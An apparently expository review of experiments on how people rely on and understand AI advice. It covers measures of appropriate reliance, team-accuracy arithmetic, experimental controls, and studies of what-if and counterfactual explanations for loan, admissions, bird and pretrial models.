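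Self-reported understanding is a separate measure, and people tend to overrate how well they could explain how something works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were better at predicting the model's behaviour afterwards. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. There may be a modest link, but this result does not justify using the ratings in place of a test.

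### From trust to reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI", while reliance is what people do with the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A user may trust a system because it agrees with her, or distrust it and still have to use it.

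People's ratings of their own reliance on an AI are only loosely related to how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings explained about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI. Following the AI more often is not necessarily better, so to assess reliance, researchers have to separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

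| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance: rate a | Underreliance: rate 1 − a |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: rate b | Appropriate override: rate 1 − b |

Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases and there are only two possible answers, so that overriding wrong advice always gives the right one. The pair is then right when the person follows right advice, which happens in a share p·a of all cases, and when she overrides wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − b). Therefore

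team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A user who follows 95% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. A second user, who follows 92.5% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 86%. The second user rejects slightly more right advice but corrects three times as many of the AI's errors.

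The pair beats the AI alone when team accuracy is greater than p. Subtracting p·a from both sides gives

(1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a)

To beat the AI, the user must correct wrong advice in more cases than she overrides right advice. When p is 0.8, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so she must override wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she overrides right advice. In the example that reaches 80%, the rates are 20% and 5%, a ratio of four to one, so the pair only equals the AI. In the other example, they are 60% and 7.5%, a ratio of eight to one, so the pair beats the AI.

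With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the rate would have to be more than 19 times as high. In the bird experiment, the AI was right on 7 of 12 photographs, so 1.4 times would have been enough if there had been only two species to choose from. Even the participants who saw no explanations beat that AI on average. Choosing a weak AI therefore makes complementary performance much easier to find, although the pair must also beat the person working alone.

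### What a single average hides

How often a person follows an AI's advice overall is a poor guide to how accurate the pair will be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two cases out of three and a person who follows it in two out of three. The pair is always right if she overrides only the wrong advice, but right only a third of the time if she overrides only right advice.

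Team accuracy alone can mislead too. A user who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both at the same rate r, so with an 80% accurate AI the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. If an explanation raises r from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises from 50% to 74%, although she is no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) make this point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* and add that two interventions can raise accuracy equally while having opposite effects on behaviour. Suppose a user follows right advice 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and wrong advice 70% of the time (b = 0.7), which gives 78% accuracy. Raising a to 0.95 or lowering b to 0.5 would each increase accuracy to 82%, but she would follow the AI more often after the first change and less often after the second.

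A combined measure of appropriate reliance can rise without any sign that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a measure by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

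The table of agreement also doesn't show whether a person who agreed with wrong advice gave in to it or had already made the same mistake. To find out, the researcher has to record a decision before the advice appears, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications and the AI is right on 80. Before seeing its advice, she is wrong on 20 of those 80. She then switches to the right answer on 12, so her relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. On the 20 applications where the AI is wrong, she is right at first on 10 and keeps her answer on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

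If she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, she accepts 13 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice. In ten of those cases, her answer was wrong from the start, and the AI only failed to correct it.

Casolin and colleagues show that these rates depend on how the researcher averages them. If one participant gets a single chance to switch to correct advice and doesn't take it, and another gets two chances and takes both, pooling the chances gives a relative AI reliance of 67%, while averaging the two people's rates gives 50%. Pooling gives more weight to people who start with more mistakes, so Casolin and colleagues average across people. The rate can't be observed for participants who never disagreed with the AI, so they assign those participants 50% by convention.

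Requiring people to record a decision before they see the system's advice may also change their behaviour. Someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to examine advice that contradicts it, and reviewers list this requirement among the measures that reduce overreliance. Results from such experiments may therefore not carry over to a workplace where the recommendation is already on the screen when the case opens.

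*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's first decisions to work out how well a person and an AI could have done together if they had made the best use of the information each had. This benchmark is fairer than perfection, because sometimes neither has the information needed to get a case right. The framework then divides the pair's shortfall from the benchmark into a loss from relying on the AI too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell cases apart.

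### When a convenient test gives the wrong answer

If an interface is meant to improve decisions, asking people to predict the model is a proxy task. It is easier to run than a real decision task, but *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that the two can lead to different conclusions.

Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with photographs of four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, and the rest had either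 the AI without explanations or no AI.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predictions right | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: decisions right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: decisions right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People in the proxy experiment trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, while people making real decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. But the second group was much worse at catching the AI's errors when it listed ingredients. A designer who relied on trust or preference ratings from the real task would have chosen the explanation that led to more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to check, so people accepted the recommendation without doing so.

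The evidence against ratings is stronger here than the evidence against prediction tests. The two explanations tied on accuracy in the proxy task, so the task missed a difference but did not favour the wrong explanation. It was also a weak test. Participants knew the true fat content, and someone who always predicted that the AI would be right should have scored about 75%, compared with the participants' 64%. A version with equal numbers of correct and incorrect AI answers might have shown a difference between the two explanations. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but only with meals and a simulated AI.

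Eleven people were asked to think aloud during the real task, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy experiment. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely. Thinking aloud can show how people reason, but it is risky to use while measuring reliance.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Someone who probes a model 30 times sees 30 outputs, while a reader of a static page may see one. If the person who probed then predicts the model's behaviour better, the reason may be that she saw more examples. To control for this, researchers can give the static group 30 ready-made examples, or pair each person who probes with a partner who sees the same probes and outputs but doesn't choose the probes. The pairing, known as a yoked control, separates the effect of choosing probes from the effect of seeing their results.

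People given the same number of examples may spend different amounts of time on them. Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same examples and let them read at their own pace, but note that one could fix the time instead. Probing a system is usually slower than reading about it, so a fixed time limit favours people who read a static page, while a fixed number of examples gives people who probe longer to think. An experimenter can limit both, or fix one and report the other.

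A group that gets the AI's advice without explanations shows how much the advice helps by itself. In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. Without the recommendations-only condition, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points rather than six. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people who also had explanations did no better than the AI.

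The test cases should be new to participants, who could otherwise pass by remembering the outputs they saw. Some should be far from any case the participants tried, because someone who tried only small increases in income may not know what happens at high incomes. Kruschel and colleagues also switch off the assistant beforehand, so that the test measures what people have learned rather than how well they can look things up. If users will always have the interface at work, a separate test with it switched on is also relevant. A test a week later shows whether the knowledge lasts.

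Researchers can log each participant's probes to check whether she used the interface. Participants randomly assigned to have a what-if screen may not use it, so a weak result could mean either that probing doesn't help or that few people probed. Comparing heavy and light users within the same group doesn't show that probing caused the difference between them, because people who probe a lot may also be more motivated.

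Finally, the groups must be large enough. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is within the range Casolin and colleagues observed for final decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 141 people per group

Kruschel and colleagues' preliminary study had 42 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, a difference would have to be about 13 points to be detected. The experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, which is enough to detect a difference of about 7 points when split into four groups.

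A person's score is also imprecise when it rests on few cases. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong on five of 12 photographs, and relative self-reliance counts only those of the five that the participant initially got right. With initial accuracy near 60%, that leaves about three decisions per person. Calibration has the same problem. For the participant with 12 right predictions out of 20, a 95% interval for her true accuracy runs from about 39% to 78%, so her mean confidence of 80% could be too high by anywhere from about 2 to 41 percentage points.

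### A model experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether what-if questions help people understand and use a loan model. She takes past loans, so she knows who repaid, and trains a model that is right on 80% of them. She deliberately builds in a fault by making the model ignore missed payments, which participants can recognise as a warning sign. Some attributes have names and others only codes, and she scores questions about the two kinds separately.

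She randomly assigns 600 people to four groups of 150. Everyone sees 24 outputs of the model in 20 minutes:

- The no-explanation group reads 24 ordinary applications with the model's decisions.
- The static group reads 24 altered applications that the researcher chose in advance.
- The interactive group alters applications itself, and the software logs each probe.
- The yoked group watches the probes of a partner in the interactive group.

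After the screen closes, each participant predicts the model's decision for 20 new applications and 20 altered ones, and gives a confidence from 50% to 100% for each prediction. The model is right on half of the new applications, and half of the alterations change its decision. Participants also fill in missing inputs, describe the rule and say where the model goes wrong. The researcher reports participants' accuracy, overconfidence and Brier score, and how much their confidence differs between right and wrong predictions.

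Next, participants decide on 40 more applications with the model's advice, which is right on 32 and wrong on 8. On half of the applications, they record a first decision before seeing the advice, and on the other half they see the advice immediately. Comparing the two halves shows whether recording a first decision changes how participants respond to the advice. The researcher calculates a, b and team accuracy for each group, and compares team accuracy with the accuracy of the model and of people's first decisions. Participants answer questions about trust and understanding after making all their decisions, so that the questions can't influence them. A week later, they predict 40 new cases.

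Before collecting data, the researcher chooses one main comparison, between the interactive and static groups' accuracy on the first prediction test. If the interactive group does better than the static group but no better than the yoked group, the benefit probably came from seeing those particular probes rather than from choosing them. If the interactive group predicts the model better than the static group but accepts wrong advice just as often, the what-if screen has improved understanding without reducing overreliance.

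## Do "why not" and "what if" questions improve understanding?

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether what-if questions improve understanding. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) found no detectable difference in understanding between people who could ask such questions and people who got no explanation. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that people who could change a model's inputs understood it much better than people who could only browse examples.

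### Learning the rules of an abstract system

Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran two experiments, with 53 and 158 participants. Their system had three inputs, called A, B and C, and its output was either a or b. It compared the inputs with thresholds, much as the bank's decision tree does. Because the letters meant nothing, participants could not guess the rules from everyday knowledge. Each participant worked through examples of the system's behaviour in one of five conditions.

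| Condition | What participants could find out |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the inputs and output of each example |
| Why | Which conditions led to the output |
| Why not | Which conditions for the other output the example failed to meet |
| How to | Which inputs would produce a chosen output |
| What if | Which output changed inputs would produce |

Participants then took tests without the explanations. They filled in missing inputs and outputs, and gave reasons in their own words for what the system had done. The researchers graded these reasons by how much of the real rule they contained.

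In the second experiment, people given why explanations got 80.0% of the answers right, compared with 74.2% for those given why-not explanations and 61.7% for those given none. The what-if group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group without explanations. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, summarise the study as showing that every type of explanation helped, which is wrong for what-if questions.

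People in the why-not group also learned fewer complete rules than people in the why group, probably because a why-not answer contains less of the rule. Suppose the system outputs a when A is above 5 and B is above 3, and b otherwise. If A is 8 and B is 6, the why answer gives both conditions, which is the complete rule for a. If A is 8 and B is 2, the answer to "why not a?" is only that B is not above 3, because A already meets its condition. To learn the whole rule, the participant also needs an example where A is too low, and then has to work out both requirements from the two answers and combine them.

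An incomplete rule can still produce good test scores. If the inputs run from 1 to 10 and all values are equally likely, someone who knows only that A must be above 5 will predict the output correctly 85% of the time, making mistakes only when A is above 5 and B is 3 or less. So the why-not group could come within six points of the why group on accuracy and still state fewer complete rules.

A what-if answer shows the participant the output for one more set of inputs but doesn't state any conditions, so she has to work out the thresholds herself. In the example with B at 2, raising A from 8 to 10 doesn't change the output, so A may seem irrelevant, as income could in the bank's decision tree.

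The what-if result doesn't rule out a small benefit. If the 158 participants were spread evenly over the five conditions, each group had about 32 people. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, groups of that size would usually reveal a difference of 10 or 11 points but often miss one of 5.

### Changing an applicant's profile

Cheng and colleagues explained a model that sorted applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. They generated 100 applicant profiles from a university's published statistics, and two of the researchers labelled each one by hand. They then trained a linear model on these labels. Like the bank's formula, it multiplied each attribute by a weight and added the results, but it used 15 attributes instead of two.

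The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five web pages. In the black-box static version, people could browse 20 profiles with the model's decisions, five from each category. In the black-box interactive version, they could change any attribute of a profile and see the new decision. The two white-box versions added a bar that showed how much each attribute contributed and where the boundaries between categories were. The control group saw only a list of attributes.

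Before the experiment, the team tested early designs with prospective and current students. One participant could not tell whether the interactive tool had registered a change, so the team added a loading animation and made the tool refresh the decision after every adjustment, even if the decision stayed the same. Without such a signal, users may think a control is broken when their change just didn't affect the decision.

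The quiz had 12 questions:

- Three asked whether raising an attribute with a hidden name would help, hurt or make no difference.
- Four asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances, for example a higher verbal or a higher quantitative test score.
- Five asked how the model would classify an applicant, or which of three applicants had the best chance.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The group averages below follow from Cheng and colleagues' regression results.

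| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Black-box static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| White-box static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| White-box interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues' figures show that three of the four explanations improved scores significantly over the control, although they write that all four did. The black-box static group's gain of 0.55 answers was only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.45, so browsing 20 profiles may have taught people nothing.

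The reported effect of interaction is 2.06 more correct answers, a 0.51-point increase in self-reported understanding and 4.75 more minutes spent. These numbers seem a little too high for a comparison of interactive with static explanations. The regression behind them has a baseline of 4.88 correct answers, about halfway between the control group and the black-box static group, so it appears to have pooled the two. In direct comparisons, participants with interactive explanations gave 1.8 more correct answers for the black-box versions and 1.5 more for the white-box versions, and took a little over four minutes longer.

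The gain in correct answers is still large, but the gain in self-reported understanding shrinks to about 0.4 points. Standard errors for differences between groups are around 0.26, so this is weak evidence that interaction made people feel they understood more.

The white-box bar raised quiz scores, but people who saw it did not report understanding the model better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it made the model look more complicated, or that the extra mental work reduced people's confidence. People who rated their technical literacy higher also said they understood the algorithm better, but they did not score higher on the quiz. People with a bachelor's degree scored about one point higher but did not rate their understanding higher. The experiment did not measure calibration, because participants did not rate their confidence in individual answers.

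Trust was the same in all five groups. In their comments, some participants objected to any machine making admissions decisions, however well they understood it. Others distrusted the attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports higher trust with interactive explanations of loan decisions, but it had only 15 participants across four conditions.

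### Why the two studies might disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Based on the standard errors in the admissions study, individual scores had a standard deviation of about two answers, so interaction raised scores by roughly 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. If the 2009 study had about 32 people per group, it was large enough to detect an effect of that size most of the time.

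Time may account for much of the difference. Lim, Dey and Avrahami took everyone through the same number of examples, while Cheng and colleagues let people stay with the interface as long as they liked. Compared with the control group, each explanation group scored higher roughly in proportion to the extra time it spent:

| Group | Extra minutes | Extra correct answers | Extra answers per extra minute |
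|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box static | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| White-box static | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Black-box interactive | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| White-box interactive | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

We would expect this pattern if interaction helped only by keeping people working for longer. But people could also have stayed longer because they were still learning. The recorded time includes answering the quiz, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. Only an experiment that fixes the time people spend could distinguish between these explanations.

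The interactive groups may also have seen more examples. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many changes people made, but in ten minutes someone could easily try more than 20.

Those examples were probably more useful too. A user who changes only one test score can see how that score affects the output. The 20 profiles on the static page differed in many attributes at once, so a reader would have to estimate 15 weights from 20 cases. A static page with pairs of profiles that were identical except for one attribute might have taught people just as much. The study had no yoked group (people who watch someone else's probes), so it can't separate the benefit of choosing a probe from the benefit of seeing only one attribute change.

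The form of the model is another plausible cause. In a linear model, the same increase in test score adds the same amount to every applicant's total, so people can learn something about all applicants from one informative comparison. With threshold rules, a change may have no effect in one example and reverse the output in another. Neither study varied the form of the model, so neither can show how much this matters. People in the admissions study didn't need to see the total change, since interaction helped about as much in the black-box version, which displayed only the four categories, as in the white-box version.

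Most attributes in the admissions study also had familiar names, so prior knowledge may have helped participants. The three questions about hidden attributes could have shown whether interaction helped without it, but Cheng and colleagues published only the total score.

Finally, the quizzes required different knowledge. Participants could say which of two changes helps an applicant more if they knew roughly how much each attribute counts, but to fill in a missing input of a threshold system, they needed some idea of where the threshold lies.

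Cheng and colleagues also leave it unclear whether participants could use the interface during the quiz. They write in one passage that people explored it and then completed a survey, but in another they refer to time spent using the interfaces to answer the questions. If the interactive tool was still open during the quiz, participants could have entered the test profiles and read off the decisions. Participants can't have done this consistently, or they would have got more than seven or eight answers right, but even occasional use would have inflated the difference between the groups.

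### Choosing inputs or receiving counterfactuals

Many researchers call counterfactual explanations "what-if" explanations, but the software usually chooses which changed case to show, not the user. Four more recent studies differ on this point.

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) let people choose inputs in a game and showed half of them counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues used fixed cases in their house-price experiment, as did Cau and Spano (2025) in their study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) let people edit photographs of birds.

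| Study | Who chose the original case | Who chose the change | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhl and colleagues | Participant | Software | 39 and 43 |
| Röber and colleagues | Researchers | Software | 236 |
| Cau and Spano | Researchers | Software | 288 |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Researchers | Participant, from a menu | 24 |

In the game, participants ran a zoo and fed a pack of small aliens called shubs. On each of 12 turns, they chose zero to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second turn, all participants saw a summary of their last two choices. The counterfactual group also saw, for each choice, a different diet that would have worked better.

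In the first experiment, the pack grew more as the amount of plant 2 rose from one leaf to five, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four leaves of plant 5. The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5.

The control group is relevant to the dispute over what-if questions because its members could choose inputs, see the outputs and try again. They showed no sign of learning from this in the first experiment, where all 19 ended with a pack of two, the smallest the game allowed.

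This may be because so few combinations of plants let plant 2 affect growth. The three relevant plants allow 343 combinations (7 × 7 × 7), and growth depends on plant 2 in only 30 of them. Someone picking diets at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 30 on every turn, and so of never seeing growth change. In the second experiment, the equivalent figure is 10 of 49 combinations, and the chance of missing all 10 on all 12 turns falls to about 6%. Some members of that experiment's control group did increase their packs.

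This fits the idea that what-if questions work badly when a model has interacting thresholds, but it isn't a direct test because the researchers never ran the game with a linear model. Players also had a reason to protect their pack rather than try things out, since the five best players in each experiment won a bonus.

The counterfactuals made a large difference. In the first experiment, the group that received them had significantly larger packs from turn 9, with a Cohen's d (the difference between groups in standard deviations) of at least 1.7. In the second, the gap appeared by turn 5, with a d of at least 1.5.

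But pack size is a poor measure of understanding here, because each counterfactual contained a better diet that players could copy without knowing why it worked. The counterfactual group also saw more examples, since they saw each better diet in addition to their own choice.

After the game, participants had to say which plants mattered and which did not. In the first experiment, people shown counterfactuals answered correctly for 3.0 plants when asked which were relevant, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and for 3.2 plants when asked which were irrelevant, compared with 2.4. Since the control group had made no progress in the game, this is decent evidence that the counterfactuals taught people more than what to copy.

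In the simpler second experiment, the two groups scored almost the same on identifying relevant plants, 3.2 and 3.0, although the counterfactual group had much larger packs. Kuhl and colleagues suspect the score was too crude, because everyone with counterfactuals identified plant 2 as relevant but only 57% of the control group did.

Kuhl and colleagues contrast their result with the failure of what-if explanations in the 2009 experiments. They suggest the results differed because their game was more engaging and alternated between learning and acting, while the earlier participants studied one explanation after another and then took a test. Their control group counts against this as a full explanation, because those players had the same game and alternation but learned nothing in the first experiment.

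The comparison also pairs the wrong conditions. A case the software picks because it gives a better result answers a how-to or why-not question, so the closer match among the 2009 conditions is the why-not group, which scored 12.5 points above the group without explanations. On that reading, the two studies largely agree. People did better when the system showed them what would have led to another result, and had much more trouble finding it by trial and error.

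### Does the benefit carry over to new cases?

The game shows that counterfactuals can help people while they are still receiving them. Röber and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's estimates once the explanation was off the screen. The model estimated house prices from ten features. Each participant got feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, an interval counterfactual (which gives ranges of values) or no explanation. Each counterfactual showed what would have lowered the estimate by 50,000, so participants could not ask about a price they chose themselves.

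In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the model's estimate and any explanation, and guessed the true price. People with interval counterfactuals guessed about 0.16 standard deviations closer to the true price than people without explanations, on the researchers' transformed scale. The effects of single counterfactuals (0.12) and importance scores (0.10) were not statistically significant.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The study also did not test how well people understood the model. People could see the model's estimate, and their own guesses tended to be worse, so anyone who stayed closer to the estimate would have improved.

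In each of the next 20 rounds, participants saw a new house without the model's estimate or an explanation, and had to predict the model's estimate as well as judge what the house was worth. The groups did not differ significantly on either question. After each answer, participants saw the true price, the model's estimate and the explanation, but these further chances to learn made no detectable difference either.

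A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is harder to learn than the two or three conditions in the alien game, and ten features give users much more to keep track of. The experiment also couldn't show whether people would have learned more by choosing which houses to alter.

Other studies have found partial benefits like these. Kuhl and colleagues describe an experiment with a made-up decision aid for people with diabetes, in which counterfactuals helped participants identify the features behind the system's advice but did not improve their task performance. Identifying those features is like stating part of a rule, whereas doing the task is like applying all of it.

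Kuhl and colleagues report from a companion study that restricting the game's software to plausible counterfactuals could make them less helpful. Plausibility matters to an applicant who has to act on the advice, but a learner may gain more from an unusual case that shows where the boundary lies.

### When counterfactuals are hard to use

Cau and Spano gave each participant either no help with loan applications, an AI recommendation alone, or a recommendation with one of four types of explanation. The counterfactual group saw three altered applications at a time, with the changed values highlighted. Everyone made eight practice decisions with feedback and then eight more without it.

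Participants rated how easy the explanations were to understand on a scale from 1 to 5. Counterfactuals scored significantly lower than feature-based explanations, which showed how much each attribute counted for or against the recommendation. People shown counterfactuals even found the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy harder to understand than people given no explanation did.

These are ratings of how easy the explanations felt. Cau and Spano did not test whether participants could predict the AI's output, so the study doesn't show that counterfactuals reduced objective understanding.

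The counterfactual group may have made better decisions. Its odds of a correct decision were about 1.5 times the odds with no AI help, but this result (p = 0.015) missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. In a later exploratory analysis, the gain came almost entirely from loans that the AI had judged wrongly. The counterfactual explanations, which people found harder to understand, may therefore have made them more careful, but the study was not designed to test this.

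Panigrahi and colleagues studied what happens when users choose the changes themselves. Their 24 participants, who varied in their knowledge of birds and of machine learning, tried three kinds of explanation for a model that identifies bird species: heatmaps, lists of concepts such as "red wing", and image regions resembling typical examples. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones. One interactive version let users hide less important parts of the explanation, and another let them see labels for parts of the bird. The third let them edit the bird using six menus, each offering the original feature and one alternative, such as a blue wing instead of a red one. Each edit could change the prediction and explanation.

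Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. Twelve of the 24 found the editing version overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. Participants generally preferred the labels to both the static and the editing versions.

The study did not test whether people could predict the model, and the explanations were mock-ups prepared by the researchers, so it provides little evidence about objective understanding. The most useful evidence is its record of how people probed. In 61 of the 72 trials with the editing version, participants often changed one part of the bird at a time and restored it before trying another.

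Changing one feature at a time is good scientific practice, and it works well when every feature contributes separately. But six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds. Someone who tries each edit separately, returning to the original each time, sees only seven of them and learns nothing about combinations. If the prediction changed only when the bird had both a blue wing and a yellow beak, testing each alone would suggest that neither mattered. A user of the threshold system would make the same mistake by raising A and B separately when both were too low.

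Even so, some participants used the edits to correct a specific error. Sixteen of the 24 were confused by the static list of concepts, where a crossed-out concept was absent from the image. Six of them already had a particular question about the list, and one edit was enough to answer it. They changed the bird, watched the list change and then read it more accurately.

People also choose different changes than search software does. Delaney and colleagues asked people to explain an AI's image classification errors by editing the misclassified images. People made larger edits than the software did, and their edits moved the images closer to a typical member of the other class. A loan applicant who makes such large changes may see an approval on the screen without finding the threshold for approval.

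## Do people who can probe a system make better decisions with it?

Liu and colleagues, who built one of the what-if screens described earlier, tested whether it led to better decisions. They recruited 3,888 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- Pretrial release: will this defendant, once released, be rearrested before trial or fail to appear in court?
- Reoffending: will this defendant reoffend within two years?
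- Biographies: does this short text describe a psychologist, a physician, a surgeon, a teacher or a professor?

In the first two tasks, participants saw the seven attributes of each defendant that the model used, including age, race and criminal history. All three models were linear, like the bank's formula.

Liu and colleagues also tested how people did on cases unlike those the models were trained on. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases within these limits and ten outside them, which involved younger defendants or shorter texts.

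Before making these decisions, most participants trained on five or six examples with explanations. The static explanation used colours to show which attributes or words counted for or against the prediction. The interactive version added a console where participants in the defendant tasks could change a copy of the profile with sliders and menus and see whether the prediction changed. In the biography task, they could delete any word. The console also listed the model's weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trying changes from the effect of seeing the weights.

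Each task had six groups of 216 people. One group worked without the AI, two trained with static explanations, and three trained with the console. During the decisions, two of the five trained groups had no help, two saw the model's prediction with a static explanation, and one had the prediction and the console.

### Accuracy and agreement

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
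| Pretrial release | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial release | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Biographies | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Every group was less accurate than the model alone on familiar cases in every task, and also on unfamiliar biographies. On unfamiliar defendants, people and the model were about equally accurate. Some groups did slightly better than the model, but never by a statistically significant margin.

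The console made no significant difference to accuracy in any task compared with static explanations. It also didn't make people less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group that kept the console while deciding agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, although the difference from the static group could be due to chance. If scores on ten cases varied only by chance, comparing groups of 216 would usually detect a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points, so the console may still have had a smaller effect.

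In the biography task, people who had help while deciding were more accurate than people who didn't. But that help always included the model's prediction, and no group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

Agreement also depended on the task. People agreed with the pretrial and reoffending models about 10 percentage points more often on familiar defendants than on unfamiliar ones, while the difference for biographies was under 4 points. They agreed with right predictions about biographies roughly 20 points more often than with wrong ones, and in some groups the gap reached 30 or 40 points on unfamiliar texts. But they tended to agree with wrong predictions about familiar defendants at least as often as with right ones. The accuracy formula given earlier implies that people who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones would do best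 to follow the model every time.

People who had the console nevertheless found the AI's help more useful in both defendant tasks. They also spent longer on the experiment, a median of 12 minutes compared with 7 for everyone else.

Light use of the console may explain part of the result. In a pilot, 15 students either hardly used it or played with it at length. One said he knew how it worked but not what to do with it. Liu and colleagues then added an example video, as well as a reminder of how many cases the participant had used the console on.

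### What people said had influenced them

After the defendant tasks, participants named the three attributes that had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used the console at any stage named age and offence type more often, and previous convictions less often, than people with static explanations. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction may reinforce people's biases and make them less likely to identify the important attributes.

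The evidence on important attributes is convincing only for the pretrial task. Liu and colleagues ranked attributes by how strongly they correlated with what defendants later did. In the reoffending data, the top three were previous crimes, age and race, so console users who named race more often and the charge less often were closer to this ranking on both.

The ranking also differs from the model's weights, but participants were describing their own reasoning, so their answers don't show how well they understood the model. The concern about bias is stronger. The models used race as an input, and someone who sees a prediction change with a defendant's race may start to rely on race too. Liu and colleagues included race and gender to see how people would use them, and say that a deployed model should leave them out.

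### Other evidence on explanations

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, included the group missing from Liu and colleagues' experiment. Some of the 300 participants saw only the AI's predictions, some also saw a rule that explained each prediction, and some had no AI. Half the participants judged whether people had high incomes, and half judged whether defendants would reoffend. Each participant made 50 decisions.

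The income model was right 84% of the time, and its predictions made people more accurate. Adding explanations made no further significant difference. In the reoffending task, where the model was right 69% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, neither predictions nor explanations made a significant difference.

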